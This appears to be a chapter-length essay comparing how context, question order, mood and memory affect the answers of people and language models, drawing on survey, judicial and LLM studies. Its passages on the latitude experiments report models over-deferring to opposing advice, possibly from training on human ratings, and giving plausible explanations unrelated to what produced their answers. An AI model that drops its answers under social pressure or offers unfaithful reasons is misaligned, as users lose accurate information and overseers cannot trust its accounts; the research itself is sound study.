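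The model satisfied it for five pairs and violated it for 13. However, Kang warns against reading much into either number, because the model was nearly certain of its answers. For 17 of the 18 pairs, it gave one answer a probability of more than 99 per cent at over half of the points where Kang measured it. When the chance that two answers differ is close to 0 or 1, *q* has to be close to 0 if the order doesn't change the model's answers, and close to 1 or −1 if the order changes one of them.

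A pair of questions could satisfy the equality and still show a large order effect. For one such pair, the model answered yes to both questions with probability 0.387 in one order, and otherwise no to both. In the other order, it always answered no to both. The two answers always matched each other in both orders, so *q* was zero, although changing the order shifted the probability of a yes to each question by nearly 39 percentage points.

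Telling the model to answer as an average American adult from the year of the survey didn't spread out its answers much, since seven of the eight pairs tested in this way remained nearly certain. Changing the labels had a large effect. For most of the questions, the model had to reply with the letter A or B, and Kang tried both ways of assigning the letters. For the Clinton and Gore questions, *q* was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other. A probability of 0.99 that depends so heavily on a letter is hard to interpret as a credence of 0.99 in anything about Clinton. (Swapping the letters also reversed the order in which the options appeared, so this may partly be an option-order effect.)

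The human percentages are pooled from many respondents, each of whom answered yes or no and heard the questions in only one order, so nobody knows whether individual people satisfy the equality. Kang points out that violations in opposite directions can cancel out in a population. Comparing a person with a single model would require questioning the same person repeatedly and erasing their memory between rounds, as in the Mr. Brown thought experiment. The audit therefore shows that question order affects this model, but not that it affects individual people differently.

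### Personality tests with and without the earlier questions

*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared a fresh context with a continuing thread. The researchers gave seven models a personality test with 120 statements, such as "Love to daydream", and five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". In one condition each statement came in a new context, and in the other the model could see all the earlier statements and its answers. To measure consistency, they ran the test three times with the options in a different order each time, and counted how many statements got the same answer in all three runs.

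| Same answer in all three option orders (per cent) | New context each time | Earlier items in view |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37 | 41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 45 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54 | 67 |

All seven models became more consistent with the earlier items in view. In fresh contexts, even the best model changed its answer to nearly half of the statements, so a fresh context doesn't remove the influence of option order. These are old models, and newer ones may do better. Keeping the earlier items in view didn't always help. When Sandhan and colleagues varied the instructions instead, it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's consistency from 53 to 33 per cent.

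They think the model follows its earlier answers as examples. When they falsified the record to show the model choosing the neutral option every time, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for every later statement, and the two GPT models chose it for about 30 to 35 of the 120 statements. Normally all four chose it only two or three times. Some of the consistency in a thread therefore comes from copying, as when survey respondents repeat an answer they remember, and such consistency is weak evidence of a settled personality. The thread also changed the personality itself, most of all for the two GPT models.

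Sandhan and colleagues also varied the order of the statements. Earlier research had found that order makes little difference to people's scores on personality tests, and the same was true of the two GPT models. But the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when all the statements about one trait were grouped together.

### Ten scores in one prompt or in ten

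*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different kind of judgement. Four models scored a description of a new business from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, including its team, its finances and its prospects of survival. The models did this 30 times with all ten criteria in one prompt and 30 times with a separate prompt for each criterion.

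The method made a statistically significant difference to 31 of the 40 averages (ten for each model). Most of the shifts were under ten points, and the largest was about 15. GPT-5 with reasoning was affected on eight of its ten criteria, so reasoning didn't prevent the effect. Carry-over may not be the only cause. A model that gets all ten criteria in one prompt has read the last one before it scores the first, so later questions can affect earlier answers, which can't happen in a spoken interview. The joint prompt also required a different format.

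A cleaner test keeps everything in one prompt and changes only the order of the criteria. This shifted all ten averages for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, by up to 12 points. The effect was smaller in the newer models, where it shifted five of the ten averages for GPT-5 and four for GPT-5 mini, by no more than about 6 points.

### What a fresh context removes

A fresh context removes carry-over, the influence of earlier questions and answers, but the wording of the question and the order of the options can still affect the answer because both are part of the prompt. When Camuffo and colleagues asked three models, in separate prompts, which of two business plans was better, swapping the order of the plans changed all three models' answers to some extent.

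A question-order effect in a thread is therefore most like the effect in people with good working memory, who still have the first question in mind. The right comparison for a wording effect in fresh contexts is still a between-person experiment.

Option-order effects in models are harder to match to those in people. A model has the whole list available, as a reader does, and readers tend to favour the first option. But Kang cites a study of 18 models in which almost all favoured the last one, as people do when they listen. Listeners probably do this because the early options are hard to keep in mind. That can't be the reason in a model that still has those options in its context, so the effect must have another cause there.

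This also means that steady answers need not reflect firm opinions. Older people with poor working memory gave the same answer about abortion whichever question came first, but nobody would infer that their opinions were firmer than everyone else's. Similarly, earlier questions don't affect a model in fresh contexts, but this is not a sign that its credences are firm. By the same reasoning, if an earlier question in a thread sways a model's answer, that alone is no better a reason to deny that the model has credences than it would be for a 30-year-old.

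The model gave its two answers about the rivers in fresh contexts, so carry-over can't have widened the gap between them. The person gave the same two answers a week apart, but she may have been talking about long rivers just before one of them, so her gap could overstate how much the wording affects her.

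## Mood, weather and hunger as unrecorded context

A person's mood and body can change in the week between the two river questions, as can what is on her mind. She may be cheerful and rested for the first question but tired and hungry for the second, and the researcher would have no record of either state. If such states affect answers, part of the gap between her 0.80 and her 0.60 may have nothing to do with the wording. The strength of this explanation depends on how much mood and hunger change what people say. The same explanation isn't available for a model, which has no body.

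### Sunny days and rainy days

The best-known evidence comes from two experiments in Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore's *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In one, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town telephoned University of Illinois students and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Some calls came on the first two sunny days of spring and others several days into a spell of rain. On a ten-point scale, students averaged 6.57 on the sunny days and 4.86 on the rainy ones, according to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden's *Subjective Well-Being* (2012).

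Rain lowered students' satisfaction with their lives unless the interviewer began the call by asking, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" Schwarz and Clore (2003) explain in *Mood as Information* that people judge their lives partly by how they feel at the moment, and stop relying on the feeling once they notice an irrelevant cause for it. In their other experiment, students described a happy or sad event in a small soundproofed room. The sad memories had less effect on their satisfaction if the experimenters had told them that the room made people tense and depressed.

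But the telephone study had only 84 participants, divided between two kinds of weather and three ways of opening the call, or about 14 per group if the groups were equal. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, worked out the spread of answers from the published statistics. With that spread, the margin of error on the 1.71-point difference is about 1.3 points either way.

Much larger studies have found far smaller effects, or none. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to an Australian survey that interviews the same people every year, so they could compare each person's answers over time. An unusually bright day (one standard deviation above average) raised satisfaction by 0.012 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The best and worst combinations of sunshine, air pressure and wind in their data differed by only 0.32 points. Feddersen and colleagues call the effect robust, while Simonsohn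 calls it "basically zero". Both can be right, because a survey with 90,000 observations can detect an effect too small to matter in any one interview. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a similarly modest effect among nearly 30,000 people in China. Lucas and Lawless found no effect in a sample of a million Americans.

Simonsohn doubts that Schwarz and Clore chose days on which the weather mattered unusually much. He notes that their result came from low satisfaction on the rainy days, which followed other rainy days, and that Lucas and Lawless found no larger effect on days when the weather was unusual for the season. He also points out that 1.7 points is more than the gap in satisfaction between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed.

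None of this settles whether mood affects answers, because the weather may hardly affect mood. The experiments in *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* changed people's moods directly, but their reports about work, health and personality changed little or not at all. A few questions, including one about job satisfaction, may have been exceptions. By contrast, *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* followed people through daily life and found that their satisfaction rose and fell with their feelings. That evidence is correlational, so something else, such as a quarrel at home, could have lowered both.

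### Judges before and after meals

Hunger seemed to have a much larger effect in a study of Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days, most of them on requests for parole. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day and stopped for a morning snack and lunch. The share of requests they granted fell from about 65 per cent to almost none during a session, then returned to about 65 per cent after each break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of refusing. The researchers couldn't tell whether the food or the rest restored the judges, and they didn't measure mood.

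Danziger and colleagues' explanation assumes that stronger cases didn't tend to come earlier. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without lawyers usually went last and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took legal representation into account. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, notes that they didn't report whether the decline was still as large.

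Glöckner shows that a judge who never gets tired could produce a similar pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. He simulated a judge who decides every case on its merits, but leaves a case for the next session if it would run past the break. In his example, with five minutes left, 12 per cent of the cases that would end favourably are short enough to start, compared with 46 per cent of the others. Since 36 per cent of all rulings were favourable, the share among cases heard at that point is

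$$\frac{0.36 \times 0.12}{0.36 \times 0.12 + 0.64 \times 0.46} \approx 0.13$$

The rate has dropped from 36 to 13 per cent without any hunger or fatigue. The postponed cases then come first in the next session, which raises the rate there. (The 12 and 46 per cent imply that hearing times varied less than Danziger and colleagues recorded, and a wider spread would make the drop smaller. Glöckner got a similar curve with a more realistic distribution, however.)

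Glöckner's simulated judge has to guess which cases will be long, but Danziger and colleagues say that the real judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. When Glöckner removed this foresight, the decline in favourable rulings disappeared. It came back when he also dropped the last 5 per cent of rulings in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had, and made each ruling slightly resemble the one before.

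The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. A drop from 65 to 5 per cent equals a difference of 1.96 standard deviations. In *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (Nautilus, 2017), the psychologist Daniël Lakens compares this to the difference in height between Dutch men and women. He argues that if hunger affected minds that strongly, nobody would need a study to discover it, and schools would have stopped teaching before lunch. This is a good argument against hunger causing the whole drop, but hunger could still explain part of it.

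Later studies of courts are consistent with a smaller effect, though hunger is not clearly the cause. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, examined 96,318 pretrial release decisions in an American city. After adjusting for differences between cases, they found that release rates fell by about 6 points in the hours before lunch and before dinner. The rates didn't recover just after the meal and stayed flat for the rest of the shift, although they should have risen if food or rest had restored the judges. In Arkansas traffic courts, Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, found that judges dismissed about 30 per cent of charges at the start of a session of first hearings and under 18 per cent at the end, but found no such decline in trials.

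Fasting seems to have the opposite effect. *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) studied about half a million cases. Muslim judges acquitted around 40 per cent more often during Ramadan, according to The Vibes' *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient*, while judges of other religions showed no increase. But Ramadan is a time of religious devotion as well as hunger, so its religious meaning may explain the leniency.

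### Whether the body varies answers or steadies them

A change in bodily state can lead someone to answer the same question differently at different times. A state that persists can affect all of a person's answers, as when a gloomy afternoon leaves someone gloomy throughout a long questionnaire.

The evidence supports the first effect but suggests that it is usually small. That evidence comes from judgements about one's own life and about other people's freedom, and a credence about rivers may be even less sensitive. When Feddersen and colleagues looked at satisfaction with nine specific things, such as health, safety and free time, they found almost no effect of weather. They think people rely on their feelings when a question is hard to answer, such as one about life as a whole. Feeling cheerful also has no obvious bearing on which river is longer. The largest weather difference in the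 Australian data was about 3 per cent of the scale, much smaller than the 20 per cent gap between 0.80 and 0.60.

There is less support for the idea that the body steadies people's answers. None of these studies tested it directly, because none held someone's bodily state fixed while varying the wording. But if putting people in a good or bad mood hardly changes their answers, an unchanged mood is unlikely to explain why their answers stay alike. Simonsohn reports that lasting differences between people account for about half the variation in the Australian satisfaction scores. This shows a stable background, but that background includes temperament and circumstances, and the figure doesn't separate out the body's contribution. These studies also don't show what would happen to someone without bodily feelings, since all their participants had them.

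Even a constant mood wouldn't necessarily make the two river answers agree. If it raised both by 0.05, they would be 0.85 and 0.65, and the gap would be the same.

### What varies when the text stays the same

A model's answers to identical text can vary too, most obviously because the software draws each token at random. Like a passing mood, the draw can change the answer to the same question, but it has no effect on the next conversation. Software normally generates these draws from a starting number called a seed, so a researcher who records the seed can usually repeat them.

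Rounding is a less obvious source of variation. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Thinking Machines found that in a hosted model, this order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together, and therefore on how many other people are using the model.

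Thinking Machines sent a Qwen3 model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different replies. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". When Thinking Machines kept the order of the calculations the same, all 1,000 replies matched.

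A busy server is probably the closest thing a model has to bad weather. It is an outside condition unrelated to the question, and the user can't see it. It may last for several conversations in a row if they all take place at a busy hour, but the model doesn't carry it from one to the next. The rounding differences it can cause tend to change a token only when two candidates are almost tied, so they can't plausibly explain why one wording reliably gets a credence of 0.80 and another 0.60.

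A model might also have internal states that work somewhat like emotions. An insulting message might produce a pattern of activity that makes the model's later replies more hostile. In a standard model, this pattern could last for the rest of the conversation but would not carry over to a new one, which would not contain the insult. Only the tendency to react this way would persist, because it is in the weights. By contrast, a person who is insulted at breakfast may still be irritable when a stranger calls with a survey.

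### Replaying the input

A researcher who runs a model herself can save its entire input and resend it, either unchanged or with one word changed. She could present the same parole file as the first case in one session and the twelfth in another, while controlling everything else. Nobody can do this with a judge, who would remember the file and would not be in the same condition twice. This is partly why the dispute about the Israeli rulings has relied on interviews, statistical adjustments and simulations.

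The log has to be complete, and a chatbot user's record of a conversation may not be. It may lack the model's hidden reasoning and any instructions or date the company added to the text, and the company may replace the model without telling her. A survey researcher's record of a respondent also has gaps, but somebody could have saved the chatbot's missing text, whereas no researcher can save a person's whole state and restore it a week later.

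A simple equation shows what replay adds. Suppose an answer *A* is the sum of a credence *c*, a push from the wording *w*, a push from bodily state *s*, and chance *e*. If a person's credence stays the same, the gap between her two answers is

$$A_1 - A_2 = (w_1 - w_2) + (s_1 - s_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

She answers each wording only once, so the researcher can't separate the three parts. A model in fresh contexts has no bodily term, and chance averages out over many repetitions, so the remainder is close to *w*₁ − *w*₂.

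Wording accounts for all of the model's inconsistency and only part of the person's, but this is at most a weak reason to consider the model's more damaging. The weather and mood studies suggest that bodily influences are usually small. Even where they are large, they hardly strengthen the case for attributing a credence to the person, because rain in Illinois is no more evidence about the length of the Danube than a change of wording is. A person whose stated credence depends on both has two irrelevant influences on it instead of one.

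The credence *c* has also dropped out of the equation, so even an exact measurement of the gap can't show whether the model has a credence. In this respect, replay only makes prompt-dependence easier to see. A researcher can no longer attribute a large gap to a bad day, but she can discover that a gap she had blamed on the wording came from an instruction present in only one of the two conversations.

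## Hiding a model's first answer from it

A researcher who can edit a model's input can delete the model's first answer, ask the question again, and see how much of the model's consistency came from reading that answer. Nobody can remove a single answer from a person's memory in this way. Patients with amnesia are the closest human case, but they forget far more than one answer.

### Two rounds of questions about latitude

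Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran this experiment on five models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. In the first round, the model answered "a" or "b" to a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3, and the researchers recorded the probability of each letter. Gemma's raw probabilities were more extreme than its accuracy justified, so the researchers recalculated them at a temperature of 3.3, at which they roughly matched how often the model was right on 40,000 other questions. This turns a raw probability of 0.99 into a confidence of about 0.80.

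In the second round, the prompt repeated the question, followed by either the model's first answer or "xx". It then gave another language model's supposed answer to the same question, along with that model's stated accuracy, from 50 to 100 per cent. This adviser was fictional, so the researchers could choose its answer. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, opposed it, or was made neutral by replacing the adviser's answer with "xx". The model then gave a final answer. Gemma did this for 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations of conditions.

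Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when it could see that answer, and in 32.5 per cent when it couldn't. Most of the changes followed opposing advice, which overturned 39.2 per cent of visible answers and 85 per cent of hidden ones. With neutral advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, but the published averages imply that it changed about 12 per cent of hidden ones.

Seeing its answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on average, after allowing for the advice. Neutral advice again gives the cleanest comparison, because the second round then contains no new information about the city and confidence should not change. Gemma's average confidence was within 0.001 of that ideal when the answer was hidden, but 0.210 too high when it was visible. Gemma kept every visible answer under neutral advice, so its accuracy can't have improved along with its confidence.

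Chen and Risen's objection, that a choice can reveal a preference without changing it, doesn't apply here. Gemma chose its answer before the researchers showed or hid it, so whatever the choice revealed holds equally in both conditions.

### How far advice should move a confident model

To judge the model's response to advice, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the model's confidence in its answer is *p*, and an adviser with accuracy *r* picks the other option, its new confidence should be

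$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

Suppose *p* is 0.80 and the adviser is right 70 per cent of the time. Confidence should then fall to 0.63, and the model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than *p*.

When Gemma couldn't see its answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by 2.58 times as much as it should have under the rule, averaged over all levels of accuracy. In the example, a drop that large would take it from 0.80 to 0.37. Agreeing advice had about the right effect, at 1.1 times the ideal. The prompt stated that 50 per cent accuracy was chance on these two-option questions, yet when an adviser with that accuracy disagreed, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 0.77. For advisers with 60 and 70 per cent accuracy, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96.

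Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings of replies may have made models too deferential. A model that abandons its answer because a coin flip went against it is showing a context effect, whatever the cause.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Neutral | Shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
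| Agreeing | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agreeing | Shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposing | Shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

The figures are the average gap between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal confidence, with positive numbers for overconfidence. The two Gemma models came fairly close to the ideal when they could see their first answer and the adviser opposed it, but only because they gave too much weight to both their own answer and the opposing advice, and the two errors offset each other.

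OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, doesn't output its probabilities, but it too changed its answer less often when it could see its first answer (18.1 per cent of cases) than when it couldn't (42.6 per cent). A small DeepSeek model couldn't follow the advice and changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it.

### Whose answer it appears to be

Gemma might have copied the answer it saw without reading the question again. To check, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5 per cent of these planted answers but only 8.8 per cent of its own answers, so it was still reading the question.

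Another possibility was that text in the context outweighs whatever a model has to retrieve from its weights. In a further experiment, the cities were fictional and the prompt listed the latitudes of all 400, so the facts and the first answer were both in the context. The bias remained: Gemma changed 17.2 per cent of visible answers and 33.2 per cent of hidden ones. (The paper's text calls this bias no different in size from the original, while a caption calls it significantly smaller. The gap was 16 points here and 19 in the main experiment.)

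The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2 per cent of cases when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks only to its own answers. That seems broadly right, but the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which could have been a reason to ignore its answer.

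Tests on newer models support the idea that attribution matters. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed an answer to a multiple-choice question either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. They then measured the model's confidence that the answer was correct. On average, six open models were 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer was in their own turn, depending on the measure of confidence. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 8 to 22 points.

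The models had not chosen these answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each question's four options in the model's turn, one at a time. Some wrong options that got a confidence near zero in the user's message got up to 60 per cent in the model's turn. In the version that asked for a percentage, the question also changed from "the answer" to "your answer", so the position of the text may not be the only cause.

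Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100 per cent. The totals averaged between 198 and 315 per cent when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135 and 243 per cent when they came from the user. The second range is closer to 100 per cent, but neither set of confidence figures can be credences in the four options.

When a choice is arbitrary, an earlier answer can almost completely determine a model's later one. In one of Shkolnikov's tests, the software drew one of ten options at random and added it to the conversation as the model's choice. The model's later preference matched that option in about 99 per cent of continuations, and its explanations fitted whichever option was drawn. A model's plausible reason for an earlier answer is therefore poor evidence that the reason helped produce that answer.

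### The same bias in people

Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to favour an option because one has chosen it. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which of two directions a field of moving dots was drifting in, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned heavily towards the side they had picked. One explanation is that people commit to a choice and stop tracking how likely the alternatives were, which saves effort and keeps their answers consistent. *From a Measure of Confidence to a Measure of the Level* describes a related effect in people who are asked the same question several times. They tend to repeat their answers and are most confident in the one they have given most often.

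Some of this may be reasonable, because someone who saw the dots only briefly may have forgotten the details by the time she makes her estimate, and her choice is then a record of evidence she no longer has. This justification doesn't apply to Gemma. The question was still in its context and its weights hadn't changed, so it could work out again anything about the city that its first answer recorded.

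The human bias also seems to depend on ownership. Kumaran and colleagues compare their result with a 2007 study by Henkel and Mather, in which people's beliefs about what they had chosen shaped how they remembered the options. *Kernels of selfhood* (2025) points to a similar pattern in GPT-4o. It reports that after GPT-4o wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, its attitude to him shifted in the direction of the essay. The shift was much larger when the prompt appeared to let GPT-4o choose which essay to write. In dissonance research, people likewise change their attitudes more when they think they acted freely.

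The mechanisms may still differ. A choice may keep influencing a person who has forgotten it, though the amnesia studies did not settle this. In a standard model, a choice has no further effect once the text recording it is removed. Nobody can directly compare the size of the bias in models and people, because that would require hiding a person's answer from her.

### What survives when the answer is hidden

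After neutral advice, GPT-4o changed 0.7 per cent of its answers when it could see its first answer and 35.2 per cent when it couldn't. A researcher who asked it the same question twice in one thread would have found its answers almost perfectly consistent, but would have been wrong to infer that its credence was that stable.

A model's consistency with its earlier text isn't always useful either. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models can often reply just as well without their own past responses. In one example, a user received code for one method of plotting data, then asked for a different method. With its previous reply in the context, the model carried over a setting from the old method, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was left out.

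Yet Gemma kept most of its answers in the latitude experiment when they were hidden from it. Even with neutral advice, the more confident it had been in the first round, the less likely it was to change a hidden answer in the second. It can't have read its earlier confidence, because the researchers took that figure from its probabilities and never put it in the conversation. The obvious explanation is that the weights respond to the question in much the same way each time. We would expect this if the model had a lasting credence about the city.

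The relationship was close to a straight line, with an *R*² of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect fit). But the fit used average rates of change within bands of confidence, which hides how much individual questions varied. The original question also stayed in the context word for word, so the experiment tested only whether the model's confidence held up when the text after the question changed. It did not test rewordings of the question, so a model could pass and still give conflicting answers to the two river questions.

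Replacing an answer with "xx" also changes the prompt. The model was told that its answer had been replaced and that it could change this answer if it wanted, which might have hinted that something was wrong with the answer. Under neutral advice, hiding the answer left GPT-4o's average confidence 0.154 below its first-round level. The researchers measured confidence from token probabilities rather than sampled answers, so random sampling can't explain the fall, and the added text must have caused it. The figure for Gemma 3 12B was only 0.001, but it is also an average, so rises on some questions could have cancelled falls on others.

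So a model whose first answer is hidden is more like someone looking at her own questionnaire with the answer blacked out than someone who has forgotten what she said. This doesn't undermine the finding that seeing the answer inflates confidence, because the prompts that showed the answer contained much of the same surrounding text. But we can't use the hidden condition to measure what the model's confidence would be without any influence from context.

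### A belief in one context and a decision in another

Asking a question again in a fresh context removes the need to mask the model's first answer with "xx". Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured its confidence in its answers. They then asked the same questions in a separate prompt, where they let the model decline to answer and falsely warned it that some questions might have no correct option.

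GPT-4o declined 56.6 per cent of the time, and its confidence in the first prompt helped to predict when. Each extra 0.1 of confidence made it about 12 percentage points less likely to decline. Once the researchers knew its confidence, knowing the question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs, improved the predictions only a little. Confidence predicted declining far better than anything else they tried, but the predictions were still rough. GPT-4o still favoured its first choice among the four options in 82 per cent of cases, although it had no access to that choice and the instructions were quite different.

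They also intervened inside Gemma 3 27B by comparing its internal activity when it was confident and when it wasn't, then adding the difference to its activity on new questions. It declined 66.5 per cent of the questions under the strongest push towards low confidence, and only 7 per cent under the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that an internal state drives the decision to answer or decline, but it is less clear that the state is confidence in an answer. The researchers had sorted the examples by how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of declining, so the push may partly have been towards answering.

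Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, tested whether the probabilities that models state could be the beliefs behind their decisions. In experiments with people, asking for a belief can influence the decision that follows, so they asked models for each in a separate context. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a disease, then gave it the same details in a new context and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems.

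One of their tests checks whether a model's decisions depend on anything besides its stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of having a disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. If its decisions depend only on the 0.30, it should diagnose the sick patients no more often than the healthy ones. If it diagnoses the sick ones more often, it must be using information that isn't in the number.

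All 16 combinations of model and medical problem failed this test, but often by a small margin. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, knowing who was really ill reduced the error in predicting its decisions by 0.2 to 11.5 per cent. The largest reduction was 22.8 per cent, for DeepSeek R1 on children with a fever. Some of these reductions could be due to details of a case that affected the decision for other reasons, but when the researchers allowed for those details, a significant mismatch remained in 12 of the 16 combinations.

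The models did better on a second test. Its rule is that when a model states a higher probability of disease, it should never be less likely to choose diagnosing the disease over ruling it out. Only Llama 4 Scout, on diabetes, clearly broke this rule. Passing these tests can't prove that a model has beliefs, though. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that reported random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the first test.

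Good decisions didn't guarantee coherent probabilities either. If half of all patients have a symptom, and a model puts the risk at 0.6 with the symptom and 0.2 without it, then it should put the risk at 0.4 when it isn't told whether a patient has the symptom. All the models tended to break this rule by a wider margin than a simple statistical model trained on the real frequencies. The models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities weren't reliably better at following it.

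Yamin and colleagues also varied the instructions for the same patient. They told the models that the probabilities would be scored by squared error or by absolute error, or told them to use Bayesian reasoning. When GPT-5 with high reasoning got the same instructions repeatedly, its answers varied by about 9 points. Changing the scoring rule moved them by 6 or 7 points, no more than repetition did, but asking for Bayesian reasoning moved them by 14. Llama 4 Scout's answers varied by about 10 points on repetition, 22 when the scoring rule changed and 27 with the Bayesian instruction. People don't always keep their stated probabilities separate from the stakes either. Over half of the participants in an earlier experiment that Yamin and colleagues cite failed a test of the same principle.

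## Long conversations and stored memories in models

Most of the models in these experiments began with nothing from earlier conversations. But in 2026, many chatbot conversations can run to the length of several novels, and the software may add notes from previous conversations before the user types anything. If people differ from models because people carry things over from one question to the next, these features might remove the difference.

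### Kinds of memory in current chatbots

The simplest kind of persistence is a longer conversation, which adds only context. Anthropic's current models can read up to a million tokens at once, and earlier turns stay in the context in full. Anthropic warns that models become less accurate and recall less as the text grows, so a model can miss something that is still in its context.

When a conversation approaches the limit, the software can replace the older part with a summary, a process developers call compaction. AWS's *Compaction*, a guide from Amazon's cloud service, explains that Claude writes the summary and the software then drops everything before it. The summary may keep a conclusion without the reasons for it, much as a person may remember what she decided but not why. The summary, too, is only context. OpenAI's version is harder to classify because it returns the compacted conversation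 as an encrypted item. UK AISI's *Compaction*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the result a "provider-specific representation". It might be ordinary text or something that was never in words, but either way it reaches the model as part of the next input.

Other systems keep notes from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a model that creates and edits files, which the developer's software stores and returns when the model requests them. The instructions tell the model to assume that its context could be reset at any moment, so it should write down its progress. Consumer chatbots save notes too. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics during a chat, and the user can read and edit them. In ChatGPT, a background process combines information from many chats and keeps it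 up to date. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is later changed to say that the user went there in July 2026.

Stored notes can affect a model's answer only when the software puts them into the prompt, like the private memory in the Hangman experiments. Until then they are outside the context. Once in the prompt, they add to the context, although the user may not know which notes the model has read. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it.

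If a model's weights changed during use, it could keep something that was not in its context. According to their documentation, the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude instead supply stored information as context. OpenAI may train its models on personal chats if a setting allows it, but that is a separate process that doesn't let a model learn from one conversation in time for the next.

Stored notes make it harder to get a fresh context. If someone asks ChatGPT the second river question in a new chat with memory on, the prompt may include the first answer. To avoid this, they can open a temporary chat and choose the "Unpersonalized" option.

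### Debates, persuasion and long books

Accumulated text can change a model's answers considerably. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled the context, and asked the question again. In some experiments, two models debated 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In other experiments, models answered 51 political questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing.

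The researchers also gave the models tasks in which an action implied a view. For instance, choosing a vegan restaurant would imply support for veganism. The table gives the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

| Model | Answers after debate | Actions after debate | Answers after reading | Actions after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
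| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

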